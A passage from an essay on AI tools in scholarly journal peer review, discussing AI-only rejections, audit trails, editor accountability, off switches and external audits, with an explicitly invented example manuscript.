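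The design notifies authors well, because they know before submitting that models will score their work and what the models may do with it. It also explains rejections fairly well. If the models reject a paper, its author receives the low scores and a written justification for each, which is more than most of the editors in Nguyen and Vuong's sample provided. But Boos describes no way to ask a person to reconsider that rejection. The author can revise the manuscript or choose the default setting for a later submission, but even then the models must pass it before human reviewers read it.

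#### Rejections that nobody sees

Boos raises the most serious objection to the opt-in setting, that it could "systematically and silently reject legitimate work" because of an unusual style or a small subfield that the models don't cover. An editor who wrongly rejects a manuscript has at least seen it and may reconsider when a similar one arrives, but under this setting nobody at the journal would see the manuscript.

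Boos proposes three safeguards. Authors have to opt in and can choose differently next time, the journal must explain the trade-off to them properly, and the system logs the scores, justifications and model versions behind every AI rejection so that someone can periodically audit the rejections as a group for bias. Only the audit could uncover a mistake the author hasn't noticed, but Boos wants it to work without a human looking at any individual rejection. Such an audit might reveal that the models reject interview studies twice as often as clinical trials, but somebody would have to read some of the interview studies to find out whether they deserved it.

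A journal could fix this by having an editor read a random sample of the manuscripts that the models reject. Authors would lose little privacy, since the system has already removed their names. This anonymity also weakens the case for rejection by AI alone. Boos wants to spare authors the shame of having an editor associate them with a failed manuscript. But under this design the editor learns who wrote a manuscript only after approving it, so a rejection by a human would be nearly as private as one by AI.

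Consent may not settle the matter either. In a panel discussion described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), editors of statistical journals disagreed about the conditions under which an author's consent might permit AI-assisted review. Nobody yet knows how often the models in Boos's system reject sound work, which is what an author would most want to know before consenting. Boos proposes to test the system first on manuscripts whose merits are already known, and then to compare AI-only, combined and human-only review on decision quality, time taken and distress caused. Until someone has run at least the first test, authors who consent can't judge the risk.

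### What the law adds

The law may offer little help to an author who gets no satisfaction from the journal. Gordo and Casanovas Romeu argue that editorial AI currently escapes explicit regulation. They call this "functional alegality", meaning that publishers who use these tools break no explicit norm, because none exists yet, while also avoiding scrutiny and leaving no trail for others to follow. In their view, those who benefit from this gap often maintain or even encourage it. They add that publishers promise a human in the loop but rarely provide a procedure through which an author in a dispute could hold that person accountable.

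The last point is the most persuasive, and anyone can check it by reading a journal's appeals page. The claim that norms don't exist goes too far, because COPE and ICMJE have both published some, but an author has no obvious way to enforce them. General law may still apply to editorial AI even without rules written for it. Gordo and Casanovas Romeu don't examine that question, and their editorial doesn't analyze statutes or court cases. They mention that their proposals correspond to the European Union's AI Act, but they don't argue that it gives a rejected author any right.

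An author's best resource is what the journal has publicly promised. If its website describes an appeals process and the journal ignores her appeal, she can quote that description to the publisher. ICMJE's request that journals publish a description of their peer review therefore helps authors, even though ICMJE has no power to compensate them.

Gordo and Casanovas Romeu would rather build safeguards into the software than enforce them afterwards. They propose that editors document every automated suggestion, correct every error and submit every decision to collective discussion. A journal with thousands of submissions could not discuss them all, but its submission system could easily list the tools that assessed the manuscript in every decision letter, so authors would be told even if the editor forgot.

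An author who went to court would have trouble proving that software had treated a whole class of manuscripts unfairly. Daniel has only his own letter, and he would need to know what happened to other studies with few wells. ICMJE tells editors to politely refuse third-party requests to use manuscripts and reviews in legal proceedings, and to do their best not to hand them over even under subpoena. This protects authors' unpublished work, including Daniel's. ICMJE also considers it best practice for journals to delete rejected manuscripts unless local regulations require keeping them, so the manuscripts that could confirm a pattern may no longer exist by the time anyone suspects one.

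## Records, named owners and the publisher's share

A journal's submission system may still hold the audit trail for a rejected manuscript after the journal deletes the manuscript itself. The audit trail records which person or program did what to the manuscript, and when. A good one could show Daniel whether an editor opened his groundwater study before rejecting it. But developers built these systems mainly to save time and money, and the records can leave it unclear whether a person or the software acted.

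### What an older system recorded

Hartstein and Blümel (2021), in *Editors between Support and Control by the Digital Infrastructure*, studied the complete histories of 14,392 manuscripts that four biomedical journals handled in 2011 and 2015. All four belonged to one publisher, which used the eJournalPress system. The histories contained 278,098 events, each with a name (such as "Review Received"), a time, and two coded identities, one for whoever triggered the event and one for whoever it affected.

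Editors triggered 112,475 of the events, or 40%. Authors triggered 47,782 and reviewers 35,714. The remaining 82,127 came from accounts with no role on the manuscript. The system recorded at least two identities for every event, so Hartstein and Blümel reasoned that some of these accounts must be the software itself. Others belonged to people, since researchers who declined to review also had no role, and the histories contained 7,743 refusals. Because the log mixed the two, nobody could tell from it how much of the work the software had done.

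To see how manuscripts moved through the system, Hartstein and Blümel drew a network with a point for each type of event and a link wherever one event directly followed another in a manuscript's history. The network had 72 points and 623 links, about 12% of those possible, and almost any step could follow any other. After removing the rare links and the points that nearly every manuscript passed through, they found two routes to a decision. Either the editor decided alone or the manuscript went to outside reviewers first.

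They compared this with the patent behind the system, *Process for computer implemented manuscript review*, which allows for much more automation. Under the patent, a publisher "can, optionally, assign an editor" to oversee the review and make the final decision. Software could assign manuscripts to whichever reviewers had done the least work, and accept or reject them by counting the reviewers' votes. Patents often cover variants that nobody plans to build, so this is weak evidence of what the inventors wanted. But the inventors evidently saw no technical need for an editor.

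The four journals did not go that far. Hartstein and Blümel found that editors made the final decisions and took particular care over rejection letters. They could rule out automated decisions at every step except the initial quality check, which manuscripts failed 418 times. Their argument that the software could not have counted reviewers' votes is weaker. They inferred this because the histories showed only that a review had arrived, not what it recommended. But they also assumed that the reviews were stored elsewhere in the same database, where software could presumably have read them.

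The log also tracked the editors, with events such as "Waiting for Editor Assignment" recording delays. The patent describes reports on whether editors have responded within a set time. An editor can use these records to chase a late reviewer, and the publisher can use them to compare editors. The histories recorded how long each step took but not whether a decision was right. An editor who knows her publisher looks at such figures has a reason to accept a machine's suggestion quickly.

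### What systems log now

Those histories predate language models in editorial offices, so they can't show how much software decides today. Many newer logs still record the same kinds of things. The American Society of Agronomy's *Audit Trail* (2021), a guide for editors who use ScholarOne, describes a list of dated actions and emails with any change in the manuscript's status. Editors must add outside emails by hand, and they can edit or delete notes in the official record. On the platform of the publisher Ubiquity, each event has a date, a user and a brief description, according to Ubiquity's *How do I view the email history for a journal submission?*

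Some logs name the software that took an action. Release notes from Clarivate, ScholarOne's former owner, give the example "This manuscript was submitted by Submission Integration". But a name in a log can mislead. In *Wrong username logged in the editorial history*, Primož, who was testing an old version of the free software Open Journal Systems, reported logging in as an administrator and then acting as other users. The log listed "admin" as the user every time, while the description beside it named the other person. Another user guessed that this was deliberate, to show who had actually taken the action. That would be a sensible rule, but an investigator would need to know it to read the log correctly.

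Wiley improved its Research Exchange log this year. According to the release notes, since March the log has shown the exact step at which an editor acted and the editor's full role, instead of generic labels and abbreviations. Since February, editors have also been able to see the screening results for every version of a manuscript, including the text-overlap score and the screeners' comments. Neither change would let an author find out which version of a program assessed the manuscript's scope, or whether the editor looked at the result.

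Another change in March makes the editor's name less informative. Editors can now save a personal sign-off and signature, which the system automatically adds to invitations and decision letters that list them as the sender. An author therefore can't take a warm closing line as a sign that the editor wrote the letter.

In October, Silverchair (2026) announced that ScholarOne users can see why the matching tool Prophy recommends a reviewer. This helps editors choose reviewers, but it will help with an appeal six months later only if the system saves the explanation.

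### What a usable record needs

To reconstruct Daniel's rejection, an investigator would need much more than a date and Ruth's name. The following entries are invented.

| What to store | Entry for Daniel's manuscript | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2; scores below 3 go on the "likely reject" list | Whether the fault that the vendor later found affected Daniel |
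| Prompt | "Rate whether the sample is large enough" | Whether the publisher asked the model a poor question |
| Output | 2 out of 10, no reasons | What the tool contributed to the letter |
| What the editor saw | Score and abstract at 9:02; full text never opened | Whether Ruth was in a position to judge the methods |
| What the editor changed | Nothing; rejected at 9:03 | Whether she corrected or added anything |
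| Who approved the setup | The publisher's operations manager, 3 March | Who can explain the threshold and change it |

The model version matters because a vendor can update a model without telling anyone, so Boos would log the exact build, prompt and settings for every review. The prompt matters most where editors can rewrite it, as in ScholarOne's AI console, because the tool may have used different prompts for two manuscripts submitted in the same month.

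The last row follows a proposal by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. They argue that organisations record technical changes but leave approvals scattered across emails and other files, so nobody can later establish who authorised what. They would store each approval beside the technical events, with the responsible person's name, reasons and conditions. In one of their examples, hospital doctors use a model to draft notes. If patients missed follow-up care, investigators would want to know how often doctors had accepted the drafts almost unchanged. A publisher could similarly ask how often its editors had accepted automated output almost unchanged.

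Ojewale and colleagues also propose a way to detect tampering with the log. For each entry, the system computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one that went into the next entry. A publisher that controls the whole log could still recalculate all later hashes, so someone outside the publisher should hold copies of some of them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest an external timestamping service as one option.

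Hashes could also help when a journal has deleted a manuscript. If the log keeps a hash of the file, Daniel can supply his own copy years later, and anyone can check whether it is the file the tool scored.

The log should also keep any specific passages a model relies on. *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History* (2026) describes a prototype that links reviewers' comments to passages in the manuscript and shows the model's assessment of whether those passages support the comments. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes a "human edit trace" that separates a model's suggestions from an author's own revisions, and a journal could keep the same kind of trace for decision letters. But each publisher would have to design its own format for now. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*,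 know of no widely accepted standard for recording AI assistance inside submission systems.

A record this detailed would track unpaid editors minute by minute. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance, and they want the system to record who views the logs. A journal could go further and open the record of what an editor saw only for an appeal, a complaint or an audit. Otherwise editors may avoid the system. Ye observes that people who expect a log to be used against them have reason to switch to private tools, and if an editor pasted a manuscript into her own chatbot, the journal would have no record of it.

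### What no log can prove

A log showing that Ruth never opened the full text is strong evidence that she didn't judge Daniel's methods. But if the file was open for 40 minutes, she may have read it carefully or left it open while she did something else.

Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. A rejection at 9:03 looks suspicious if an automated tool scored the manuscript at 9:02, but the editor may have rejected it because of something in the abstract.

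A model's stored reasons can be just as unreliable. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewing stage by stage, using records from three collections of real reviews. The model's output at each stage was fairly consistent with the stage before, but the evidence it had recorded did not consistently support its final decision. A journal could therefore keep a complete record of plausible reasons that don't explain the decision.

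### A person who stands behind each judgement

Ye accepts that a record can show where a judgement came from but not whether anyone has taken responsibility for it, and so proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints" for a manuscript's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. At each checkpoint, a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes, but nobody has to keep every prompt. Ye wrote the proposal with reviewers in mind, but it applies just as well to editors. The short position paper that presents it does not test it.

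Whoever owns a judgement about novelty should be able to name the closest earlier work and explain what the manuscript adds. If a program gives Daniel's study 3 out of 10 for novelty because of a 2019 paper on pumping stations, someone has to read that paper. Ruth can do it if she knows the subject well enough. Otherwise, she can ask a reviewer to judge the novelty or leave it out of her decision.

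An AI review may list eleven weaknesses, but only those that decide the outcome need an owner. If a reviewer noticed that Daniel had replaced his sensors, the reviewer can own that criticism while remaining anonymous to Daniel, as long as Ruth forwards Daniel's answer to the reviewer and gets a reply. A criticism that nobody will defend should not count towards a rejection. This rule will sometimes discard a correct criticism, and will do so more often as models improve, so Ruth should look for a specialist before she drops one that seems serious.

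The editor responsible for the final recommendation to reject a manuscript has to explain why its weaknesses outweigh its strengths at that journal. When one editor recommends a rejection and another confirms it, each may assume that the other has read the manuscript. The journal should decide in advance which of them will answer the author.

Checkpoints could easily become a formality. Ruth could click "I endorse this judgement" for 40 manuscripts in a few minutes. Writing a short explanation for each instead, at ten minutes per manuscript, would take her almost seven hours, and she could still have a language model do it. The required response to a challenge is harder to fake, because Daniel may ask something that the prepared explanation doesn't cover.

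The owner must also be free to refuse. If a publisher makes Ruth the owner of a score that she can neither examine nor ignore, the added paperwork still leaves her as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she can't control.

### An off switch for editors

An off switch would let an editor stop a step that she will have to answer for. Okun asked Frontiers for one without success and apparently never learned that he could pause invitations, so a useful switch must be easy for editors to find. It should also undo what the tool has already done.

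Vendors sometimes call a tool optional when it is the publisher, not the editor, who decides whether to use it. Silverchair, for example, offers its AI console to "publishers who want it". An editor may be able to rewrite what the tool is asked but still be unable to decline its output.

Some editors want more freedom to use AI as well as to refuse it. In June, Elena Vicario, Frontiers' director of research integrity, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that journals should let reviewers use AI responsibly. An editor commented that publishers use AI for quality control, while the editor's own journal bars its editors from using it even to check references or find reviewers with particular characteristics.

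Switching a tool off slows review. Most researchers decline invitations, so an editor who finds every reviewer herself may keep the author waiting for weeks. Switching tools off also means that two authors at the same journal may go through different procedures. But the best objection is that a dishonest editor could enable fraud by turning off the image checker for a friend's manuscript. Journals could deal with this by letting editors switch off tools that choose reviewers or judge a manuscript's merit, but not those that check its integrity. An editor could still overrule an integrity warning if she recorded her reasons.

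### Making publishers answer for the tools they impose

An editor who has a switch still has to know when to use it, and she can rarely test a tool herself. In its *AIRA Review Guide*, Frontiers leaves handling editors responsible for decisions and asks them to look out for reviewers who rely too heavily on AI. The warning signs it lists include repetitive language and too many dashes. Frontiers runs the assistant that reviewers are supposed to use, so it is much better placed than an editor to find out how they used it.

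A fairer arrangement would hold the publisher responsible for how a tool behaves and the editor responsible for how she relied on it. Before the publisher installed a tool, a named manager would approve it for specific tasks based on test results and state what would lead the publisher to withdraw it. If the tool turned out to penalize studies with small samples, the publisher would have to search its logs, write to the affected authors and offer to reconsider their manuscripts. The vendor could help without revealing its secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies share signed references to their own records, which would let a vendor confirm which version of the tool ran on a given date.

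This would be expensive, especially for a small university press, which would have to pay for storage, testing and reassessing old manuscripts. It could also threaten editors' independence, because a publisher that has to answer for decisions will want to control them. Okun told Singh Chawla that his former journal "wants to publish as many submissions as possible". Whether or not that is fair to Frontiers, a publisher that earns a fee for each accepted article has a financial interest in acceptance. The publisher's duty should therefore end once it has offered a fresh assessment, and an editor should decide whether to publish the manuscript.

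### Audits by outsiders

A publisher that investigates its own software may prefer to find few problems. Vicario wants editorial processes to make AI use "visible, reviewable and auditable". She was writing about reviewers, but the case is even stronger for a publisher's own tools, because authors and editors can't choose them.

DOAJ provided a basic outside check when it refused to list the journal whose software picked reviewers unsupervised. Hodgkinson (2025), in *Peer Review Week 2025, Rethinking Peer Review in the AI Era*, notes that the application had other problems too. He also says that tools for matching reviewers are hard to validate because there is no agreed standard for a good match. Reviewers often agree to review manuscripts outside their field out of interest or naivety, so a high rate of accepted invitations is weak evidence that a tool matches reviewers well.

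Dougherty and Kiesler suggest that every scholarly AI tool come with a short statement of its intended use, tested performance and known limitations. An auditor could compare that statement with the journal's logs and reread a sample of the rejected manuscripts. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At two hours per manuscript, rereading the sample would take specialists 120 hours.

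The auditors would also have to recognise a wrong rejection. Dougherty and Kiesler describe an experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees assessed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 43 of them. If experts disagree on about a quarter of papers even without software, an auditor who would have accepted Daniel's manuscript has not shown that the journal made a mistake. Auditors have stronger evidence of a mistake when a letter criticises something the manuscript doesn't contain, or when a paper was rejected for weak methods but nobody opened the file.

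### Publishing the reviews

Readers could do some of the checking if journals published their reviews. Poon, in *Beyond disclosure*, argues that a reviewer's statement about AI use cannot be audited when almost nobody can read the review. *Nature Communications* began publishing reviewers' reports in 2016 and has done so for all its papers since 2022. *eLife* followed in 2023 and *Nature* in 2025. Readers of these journals can see whether a reviewer engaged with the paper or gave only general advice.

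Poon accepts the objection that publication may make it even harder to recruit reviewers. He proposes that AI should review papers before authors submit them to a journal, so that human reviewers can use their time better. He is a director of XSci, a preprint platform that offers this service, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal.

Journals usually publish reviews only for the papers they accept, which is a problem for an author like Daniel. The publisher in Hartstein and Blümel's study released reviewers' comments and editors' letters with its published papers unless the authors objected. Its logs recorded 1,711 acceptances and 9,835 rejections, so readers could not have checked most of its final decisions. Journals could give rejected authors the same material privately, along with a record of the automated steps.

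### Journals openly edited by AI

Okun told Singh Chawla that the publisher of a fully automated journal should be honest about it and not "just slap someone's name on it". A label saying that AI does the editing would keep editors from being blamed for decisions they never made, and authors who wanted a human editor could submit elsewhere.

*HIKMA* (2025) describes a similar case, a semi-autonomous conference where software generated the manuscripts. The organisers logged two reviews of each paper, with scores, comments and a verdict, and concluded from this that the decisions were not opaque. Yuan and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt this, because recorded comments may not explain a model's verdict. A mistaken rejection also matters much less when software wrote the paper.

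COPE rules out leaving a final decision to an AI tool alone, and DOAJ wants people to check what tools produce, so a journal that was openly automated could lose its DOAJ listing and many of its authors. Publishers therefore have an incentive to keep a human name on the decision letter even if that person does very little.

The label could also become an excuse, because an author with a complaint would still have nobody to question. The publisher should therefore put a person's name beside the label and give that person the power to reverse decisions. That person would have to read Daniel's manuscript if Daniel appealed, but need not have read it before the software rejected it.
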